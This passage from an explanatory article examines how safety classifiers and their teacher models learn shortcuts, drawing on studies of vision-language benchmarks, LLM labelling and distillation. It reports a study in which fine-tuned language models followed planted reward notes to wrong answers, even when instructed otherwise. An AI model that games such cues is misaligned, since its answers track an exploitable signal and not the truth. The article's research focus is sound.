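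In other benchmarks, a model can predict the label from the request alone. HoliSafe pairs each photograph with a safe and an unsafe request, so the image alone can't distinguish the two cases. The best model reached an AUC of 0.914 without seeing any images, and seven of the 14 open models did better without images than with them.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, found the same weakness, with probes scoring well from the image alone on some data and from the request alone on other data. On MSSBench and another benchmark, VSCBench, probes without the request reached AUCs of 0.876 to 0.899 on new images. They then built pairs that matched the same photograph with a harmless request and a harmful one. A probe given a plain grey image instead of the photograph reached 0.965, slightly better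 than a probe given the photograph.

They call all of these shortcuts, but the term is a bit too strong for VSCBench. Its safe and unsafe cases share the same request, so a model is supposed to use the picture to tell them apart. A photograph of a hazard is real evidence of danger, unlike the size of the file. Still, the result shows that a high score on the benchmark doesn't prove that a model has combined the picture with the request.

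Repeated images also nearly tripled a probe's apparent detection rate. When Zhang and colleagues split MSSBench by request, 58.5% of the records shared an image with a record on the other side of the split, and the probe caught 88.0% of the unsafe cases. When no image appeared on both sides, it caught 29.9%. Cross-fitting has to avoid this kind of leakage from near-duplicates.

#### A test that needs both image and text

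Zhang and colleagues also built a test that can't be solved from the image or the request alone. Each group combines a safe scene and a hazardous scene with two requests, one to describe the scene and one to do something in it, giving four cases. Only the request to act in the hazardous scene is unsafe, and the task is to rank that case above the other three.

| | Describe the scene | Act in the scene |
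|---|---|---|
| Safe scene | safe | safe |
| Hazardous scene | safe | unsafe |

A rule that uses only the request can't distinguish the two cases in the right-hand column, so it ranks the unsafe one first at most half the time. Likewise, a rule that uses only the image can't distinguish the two cases in the bottom row. Overall AUC is less strict, because the best request-only rule ranks the unsafe case above two of the three safe ones and ties with the third, which gives (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.83. A probe could therefore score well on AUC without using the image, so the ranking within groups is the better measure.

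Probes with access to both the image and the request ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% of groups on one model and 93.0% on another. The models' internal states therefore contain information about both, but the models may not combine them. When Zhang and colleagues processed the image and the request separately and joined the two resulting lists of numbers, probes still reached 93.0% and 85.9%. All the requests to describe a scene also come from eight templates, so a probe might partly be detecting the templates.

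The same layout would suit a training set, and the company could use shortcut scores to check whether it works. It would train one cue-only teacher on the images and another on the requests, then look at how each scores the unsafe cases. In a perfectly balanced set, both teachers give every unsafe case a score of 0.5, because its image and its request each appear as often in safe cases as in unsafe ones. If the request-only teacher gives many unsafe cases a score of 0.9, the wording of the requests still predicts the label.

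## How the teacher's own shortcuts distort the scores

The teacher is a classifier with its own gaps and shortcuts. Its scores don't reflect any cue it never learned, and if it also supplied the training labels, its mistakes count as correct answers. The scores can look reasonable in both cases, so the company has to check for these problems.

### Cues the teacher never learned

Suppose a set of 1,000 texts has two equally common labels. Cue A is enough to predict the label of 300 texts, cue B is enough for another 200, and the other 500 contain neither cue. The teacher has learned cue A and guesses on the rest. It gets all 300 A texts and half of the other 700 right, for a total of 650 correct.

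If the company flags every text the teacher gets right, it flags 100 of the 200 B texts by luck. It also flags half of the texts with no cue, so a flag carries no information about cue B. Confidence doesn't help either, because a teacher that is guessing assigns a confidence of about 0.5 to both kinds of text.

The company could train five such teachers and flag only the texts that all five get right. If their guesses are independent, the probability that all five guess correctly by luck is 1/32.

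| Texts | Number | One teacher right | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue A | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Cue B | 200 | 100 | 6 |
| Neither | 500 | 250 | 16 |
| Total | 1,000 | 650 | 322 |

This works very well for cue A, whose share of the flagged texts rises from 46% to 93%, but cue B almost disappears from them. Someone who reads the 322 flagged texts may well conclude that cue A is the only cue.

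Real teachers are also less independent than this. A teacher that finds no cue often gives a default answer, and five similar teachers will probably have the same default. If all five answer "harmless" whenever cue A is missing, and half of the 700 other texts are harmless, all five are right on the same 350 texts. The company again has 650 flagged texts. It can detect this by looking at the two classes separately, because every flagged text without cue A will be harmless.

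If cue A is much easier to learn than cue B, most random seeds will produce a teacher that relies on A, so changing only the seed is unlikely to reveal B. In the experiment that ranked 37 text features by strength, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned, but this happened when two features were about equally strong.

It is better to train teachers that can't all rely on the same cue, for instance by adding five teachers with cue A removed from their input. If these learn cue B, they will all be right on the 200 B texts and about 25 others. Flagging a text when either group of five is unanimous would then flag all 500 texts with a cue and only about 31 without one. The two groups need to be scored separately, because requiring all ten teachers to be right would flag only about 16 texts in total.

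To check for a missed cue, the company can set the flagged texts aside and train a new teacher on the rest. In the example, 678 texts remain after the first five teachers have flagged theirs, and 194 of them contain cue B. A new teacher that learns B will get those right and half of the others, so its held-out accuracy will be 64% instead of 50%. Accuracy above chance shows only that some predictive pattern remains. That pattern could be the real task, so a person still has to read the texts the new teacher gets right.

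### A teacher and a classifier that prefer different cues

A teacher can also find a cue that the classifier ignores, or barely use one that the classifier depends on. The experiment on feature strength gives some idea of how often this happens. The rank correlation between its lists for probes and for fine-tuned models was 0.63, down from 0.87 on an earlier set of 21 features. The drop came when the researcher added planted marks, such as random strings, and more features related to safety, so a company that builds safety classifiers should expect the lower figure.

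Rankings agreed much better between models that had learned in the same way. The probe ranking correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the rankings from four other models, even though one of them was 19 times larger. For fine-tuned models, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.92. The training method therefore seems to matter more than the choice of model. If the company's classifier is a probe, its teacher should be a probe too, and a small model is enough.

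Model size can still matter. In *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, Abbasi (2026) trained models to recognise which of 102 web services an encrypted connection belongs to, using features such as the size and timing of the data packets. The teacher had 2.3 million parameters and the student about 101,000. Abbasi added an artificial cue with eight possible values, which matched the service with probability $\rho$ and was random otherwise. When it matches, the cue narrows the choice to about 13 services.

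Abbasi measured each model's reliance on the cue by how far its F1 score, averaged over the services, fell when the cue had a wrong value instead of the right one. The table gives this drop in points.

| $\rho$ | Teacher | Student without a teacher | Student with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| 0.9 | 10.3 | 18.5 | 19.6 |
| 1.0 | 80.0 | 94.5 | 87.0 |

Unless the cue was perfect, both students relied on it about twice as much as the teacher did. A large teacher may therefore give modest scores to examples that have a strong effect on a small classifier. The weak teachers that researchers usually choose are a safer match because they tend to exaggerate a cue rather than overlook it. The evidence covers only one artificial cue and one student size, and Abbasi doesn't claim that reliance falls smoothly as models grow.

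The company can check whether the teacher and the classifier rely on the same shortcut by testing both on the same edited messages. In the earlier example, rewriting 200 harmless messages without "kill" lowered the classifier's false-alarm rate by 19 points. If the same edits lower the teacher's rate by only 2 points, the teacher hardly relies on the word, and its scores are a poor guide to which messages made the classifier rely on it.

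### When the teacher also supplied the labels

Companies increasingly use language models to label training data. Suppose a model labels the company's 20,000 messages and marks all 1,000 that contain "kill" as harmful, including the 20 harmless ones. The word now matches the harmful label 100% of the time instead of 98%. The programmer's question scores as high as a real threat because it is now labeled harmful. Cross-fitting can't reveal the mistake because every fold contains it.

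Held-out accuracy won't reveal it either if the same model labelled the test set. Such a test can even give the worse classifier a higher score. Suppose the labelling model is wrong on 5% of messages. Classifier A copies all its labels, while classifier B copies the correct ones and fixes three fifths of the mistaken ones. B is more accurate, but A scores higher because the test counts B's corrections as errors.

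| Classifier | Agreement with the labelling model | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 95% |
| B | 97% | 98% |

B is better, but loses three points for correcting the labelling model's mistakes.

#### The kinds of mistake that language models make

Random mistakes would do less harm than systematic ones, because no simple rule predicts them. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review of the field, reports that two older models, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, label too few texts as abusive across datasets and prompts. Taking the majority answer across several prompts won't remove an error that always goes the same way. The review also mentions that many models associate demographic terms with toxicity.

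A language model can also label a text from what it remembers about the world instead of what the text says. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) calls this a "memory shortcut". In one example, the model has to record a person's occupation from a text that doesn't mention one. It answers "actor", which is factually correct, but the valid answer is that the text doesn't say. A safety label could go wrong in the same way if the model calls a harmless message harmful because it recognises a criminal's name. A classifier trained on these labels could then learn to treat the name as a sign of harm.

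The three models in that study never chose a remembered answer when the text contradicted it, so the problem arises mainly where the text doesn't give the answer. Prompts that threatened the model with evaluation or rewarded particular answers raised the rate of memory shortcuts by 8.7 and 12.4 percentage points. The company should therefore keep the labelling prompt neutral and allow "cannot determine" as an answer.

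The survey *From Selection to Generation* (2025) warns that using one model to both write and label texts can amplify the model's tendencies and make its performance look better than it is. If a model writes the company's harmless examples containing "kill", that model should not also label them.

*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) found that small classifiers trained on LLM-generated labels were less accurate and less stable, and stopped improving early. These problems were worse for rare classes. Filtering the labels and combining several models reduced the problems but did not eliminate them.

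#### Better labels, but a compromised test

Labels made by a model can still be better than the ones they replace. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, started from public safety datasets in which many labels came from keywords. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro relabel each text in context, which changed 20.9% of the 48,218 labels. Nearly 97% of the changes were from a violation to harmless, as one would expect if keywords had caused many false alarms. Avinash and colleagues audited samples of the changes by hand. The new labels probably contain far fewer keyword shortcuts than the old ones.

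However, the 48,218 texts are the training and test sets combined, so Gemini revised the answers on both. Any remaining mistake that the new guard learned from Gemini counts in its favour on the test. That makes comparisons with guards that learned from other labels somewhat unfair, and we can't determine how unfair from the hand audits.

#### An independent test set

A more careful design comes from da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. They wanted guard models small enough for an ordinary processor, so they had Llama Guard 3 8B label about 97,000 prompts and trained small students on the result. Their test set has 6,361 prompts whose labels come from the original benchmarks, not from Llama Guard. With labels from the teacher, as they point out, every score would measure agreement with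 the teacher instead of accuracy. (They did use the same benchmark to choose the teacher, which gives it a slight advantage.)

Some of their training data came with answers that didn't depend on the teacher, and this exposed two blind spots:

- Llama Guard often missed personal information, so they added the right category to 1,711 artificial texts known to contain it.
- It also called some prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench safe, although those collections contain only harmful requests. A smaller Llama Guard corrected about 140 of these labels and the source's own categories corrected 11. They dropped the remaining 90.

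The company can repeat this check with little effort by running its labelling model on a few collections where the answer is known in advance. The corrections made no clear difference to a small student model's accuracy, but that comparison used only one training run.

Without harmless prompts, the test would have missed a weakness in one student, a simple classifier based on word and character counts. It scored higher than any other student on the main set of harmful prompts, where the task was to name the type of harm. But it also flagged 25.2% of 600 harmless prompts, many of which resembled violations. Llama Guard flagged 4.8% of them, and a student with half a billion parameters flagged 3.8%.

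All the models also missed many harmful prompts. Of 5,761, Llama Guard missed 1,520 and the half-billion-parameter student missed 1,683. These similar totals don't prove that the student inherited the teacher's misses. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 444 of the same prompts. A much larger overlap could mean inheritance, but it could also mean that some prompts are hard for any model. To tell which, the company could train a second student on human labels and check whether it misses the same prompts.

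#### Strong students with weak teachers

A capable pre-trained student sometimes becomes more accurate than the weaker teacher that labelled its data. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. If the student also avoided the teacher's shortcuts, the company wouldn't need to worry much about cue-driven labels.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2026), in *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, found that it depends on the data. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the share of cue-contradicting examples in the data that the teacher learned from, $\eta_u$ the share in the data it labels for the student, and $\eta_t$ the share in the test data. They analyse a simplified regression problem. If the two models represent the cue in unrelated ways and the teacher labels plenty of data, the part of the error due to the shortcut is proportional to

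$$(\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2 \text{ for the teacher} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2 \text{ for the student}$$

with the same constant in both cases. Suppose 5% of the teacher's data contradicts the cue and half of the test data does. The teacher's term is $0.45^2$, or about 0.20. If the student's data also has 5%, its term is zero, so it avoids this part of the error entirely. If the student's data has 50%, its term is the same as the teacher's.

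Adding cue-contradicting examples to the student's data normally helps, but it may not help when the teacher has rarely seen such examples, probably because the teacher then labels most of them wrong. The student can end up worse than the teacher. When these examples make up 40% of the teacher's data and 10% of the student's, the terms are 0.01 and 0.09.

Experiments on four image datasets mostly agreed with the theory. When the teacher had learned from imbalanced data, the student's advantage was positive on all four datasets when its own data was equally imbalanced, and the advantage shrank as the student's data became more balanced. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, having more images that contradicted the cue helped.

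Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy. After the first round of training, they keep only the examples on which the student is most confident and train it again with the loss

$$\frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

where $p$ is the student's probability for the teacher's label and $q$ is between 0 and 1. The usual loss, $-\log p$, grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, but this one never exceeds $1/q$. A wrong label from the teacher therefore has less influence on a student that confidently disagrees with it. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of models, datasets and settings.

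When the teacher's data is imbalanced and the student's is balanced, selecting confident examples removes a larger share of the ones that contradict the cue. That helps because many of their labels are wrong, but the company would lose its most useful messages. If it collects extra harmless messages containing "kill", it should pay people to label them. All of these experiments used images and trained only the last layer of each model, so the results may not carry over to text.

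### Cues that always match the label

Wrong labels aren't necessary for a cue to become perfect. Sometimes every label is right and the cue simply has no exceptions. Let $c(x)$ be the label that the cue points to and $r(x)$ the label that the real rule gives. Then for every training example,

$$\hat y_{\text{cue}}(x_i) = c(x_i) = y_i$$

$$\hat y_{\text{rule}}(x_i) = r(x_i) = y_i$$

When the training data has no exceptions to the cue, a teacher that follows the cue and one that follows the rule make the same hard predictions, so every example gets the same score from both. Adding teachers or folds doesn't help, because the held-out examples have no exceptions either. A cue-only teacher can still show that the cue is enough to predict the labels, but it can't rank the examples.

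Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, tested what models learn in this situation. They fine-tuned three language models, each with 8 to 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The correct option was marked "(Reward: 5)" and the others "(Reward: 0)". All the training answers were correct.

When the high reward was moved to a wrong option, models trained with the notes chose that option on 97% to 100% of the questions, compared with 12% to 16% for models trained without the notes. "Temperature" and the made-up word "florp" had the same effect when used in training, so the effect didn't depend on the word "reward".

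The models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly on average without any notes, so an ordinary test would have given little sign of a problem. The damage was easier to see on mathematics questions, where accuracy without the notes fell to between 32% and 41%, compared with 81% to 87% for models whose notes had marked the correct answer only half the time.

Including some wrong notes in the training data made a model much less likely to follow misleading ones. On a set of science questions, a model followed misleading notes 5.3% of the time when half of its training notes were right, and 94.6% of the time when all of them were. Telling models to ignore the notes didn't work. Two of them still followed misleading notes on 97% and 100% of questions when given this instruction at test time. Adding the instruction during training didn't help either, presumably because the notes were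 still always right.

Error-based scores become less useful as exceptions become rarer, as an experiment with chest X-rays shows. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, added a small square to the X-rays so that it correlated with a collapsed lung. They compared how often a network detected the disease in images where the square pointed to the right answer and in images where it pointed to the wrong one. The table shows the gap between the two rates, in percentage points, with ordinary training and with *Just Train Twice*, which gives extra weight to the examples a first model got wrong.

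| Match between square and disease | Ordinary training | *Just Train Twice* |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 38.7 | 26.1 |
| 85% | 73.5 | 53.3 |
| 95% | 91.2 | 94.6 |

At 95%, the method no longer helped. Boland and colleagues left it out of the comparison at 100%, where there are no cue-contradicting examples for it to find. They used its recommended settings without tuning them for this data, so tuning might improve the result at 95%.

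With a perfect cue, the company has to examine the input fields instead of the scores. Jia and Wu suggest listing every field the model sees, checking how well each one predicts the label, and starting with the most predictive. The company then edits that field in a test set, as with "kill". Suppose every harmful message in the company's data arrived through a complaint form and begins with "Complaint:". The company can add the word to harmless messages and delete it from harmful ones. If the classifier's decisions change, the company should remove the word from all messages before training again.

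The company can easily delete a prefix, but for a cue that can't be deleted, such as the language of a message, it would need new messages that break the pattern.

### Whether shortcuts pass from teacher to student

Some companies go beyond scoring and train the student on the teacher's outputs. A shortcut in the teacher might then reappear in the student. Studies disagree about this, partly because they measure different things.

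Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, trained language and image models of several sizes with nine methods, most of them designed to reduce shortcuts, then used the larger models to teach smaller ones. They measured shortcut reliance as the gap between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on a challenge set or the worst-performing group. The students generally relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did. Larger teachers did not always produce better students. For the smallest students with ordinary training, replacing a medium-sized teacher with a larger one increased the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

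A student that does worse than its teacher hasn't necessarily inherited the teacher's shortcuts, because small models may rely on shortcuts more anyway. A fairer comparison is with a student of the same size trained without a teacher. Cheng and colleagues found that in this comparison too, having a teacher widened the gap in accuracy between ordinary and challenging examples, but mainly by raising accuracy on the ordinary ones. Accuracy on the challenging examples hardly changed. These results therefore show that distillation fails to improve how a student handles cue-contradicting examples, not that it makes the student worse at them.

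The traffic experiment points the same way. At $\rho = 0.9$, the student with a teacher relied on the planted cue slightly more than the one without, and at $\rho = 1$ it relied on it less. Abbasi concludes that the student's size determines its reliance, not distillation. The guard models fit this as well. The word counter and the half-billion-parameter student learned from the same Llama Guard labels, yet the word counter raised more than six times as many false alarms. (The two also compensated for rare classes in different ways, which may explain part of the difference.)

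In another part of Abbasi's experiment, the student did pick up the excess confidence that the planted cue had caused in its teacher, even though the student never received the cue. Its calibration error was 0.9 percentage points higher than that of a student whose teacher had not learned the cue, because it was more overconfident. Its accuracy was the same, and it was slightly better at noticing traffic from unfamiliar services.

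Boland and colleagues used a clean teacher to protect a student from a shortcut. The teacher learned from a small set of X-rays without the square, while the square matched the disease perfectly in the student's data. With ordinary training, the gap in detection rates was 100 points. The gap fell to 8 points when the student also had to match the predictions that small probes made from the teacher's inner layers, but only to 66 points when it had to match just the teacher's final output.

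They then included the square in a few of the teacher's training images. When the square was always in the same place, the student got noticeably worse even if only 5% of the teacher's positive images (about 15) contained it. When the square's position varied, which makes it harder to learn, the student did about as well as a model trained on clean data, even at 15%. The student's own data also contained the square, so the student may have got worse because the teacher no longer kept it from learning the shortcut there, rather than because the teacher passed the shortcut on. Either way, the easiest cues are the most important to remove from a teacher's training data.

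#### What hard and soft labels carry

A teacher can pass on only its predicted class (a hard label) or its full probabilities (a soft label). If it classifies the programmer's question as harmful, a hard label passes on that mistake in full, while a soft label may preserve some uncertainty. Suppose the teacher gives real threats a 0.98 probability of being harmful and the question 0.60. Hard labels mark both as harmful, so "kill" becomes a perfect cue. With soft labels, the student can still learn that the question is different. But if the teacher also gives the question 0.98, the soft label is almost as wrong as the hard one.

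Soft labels also contain information about the classes the teacher rejected, but those probabilities are tiny when the teacher is very confident. A higher distillation temperature makes them larger. At a temperature of 4, the probabilities [0.98, 0.015, 0.005] become about [0.62, 0.22, 0.17]. With only two classes, as in the company's case, each label provides just one independent number, because the two probabilities sum to 1.

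Abbasi tested how much of this extra information reaches a student. He had teachers and students rank traffic by how unfamiliar it looked, then measured whether each student's ranking moved towards its own teacher's rather than that of another equally accurate teacher. Soft labels at a temperature of 4 shifted the correlation by 0.007 towards the student's own teacher. The same teacher's hard labels, or its soft labels at a temperature of 1, produced no clear shift. The 0.007 shift is small, but two teachers that differed only in their random seed produced larger shifts of about 0.02, and a teacher with a different architecture produced a shift of 0.04.

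Hard labels remove the teacher's confidence but still keep all of its wrong answers. If those answers follow a cue, the student can learn the cue from them. Abbasi's results don't rule this out, because the teachers were right about 96% of the time on recent traffic, and the test measured how students rank unfamiliar traffic, not whether they copy cue-driven mistakes.

One possible remedy is to filter out the parts of the teacher's output that don't depend on the input. *When Teachers Mislead* (2026) does this for language models when the student writes text and the teacher supplies a target for every token. Students trained this way can pick up the teacher's habits, such as its formatting or stock patterns of reasoning. The method compares the student's and teacher's predictions with and without the original prompt, then drops tokens where the teacher's influence is strong but hardly depends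 on the prompt. It produced better students than ordinary distillation.

A company could run a similar test before training its classifier on the teacher's labels. It would give the teacher each full message, then only the suspected cue, such as the word "kill". If the teacher gives the same label with 98% confidence both times, the rest of the message had little effect, and a person should check the label. Many of the flagged labels will be right, as they are for most of the threats, but the programmer's question will be flagged too.
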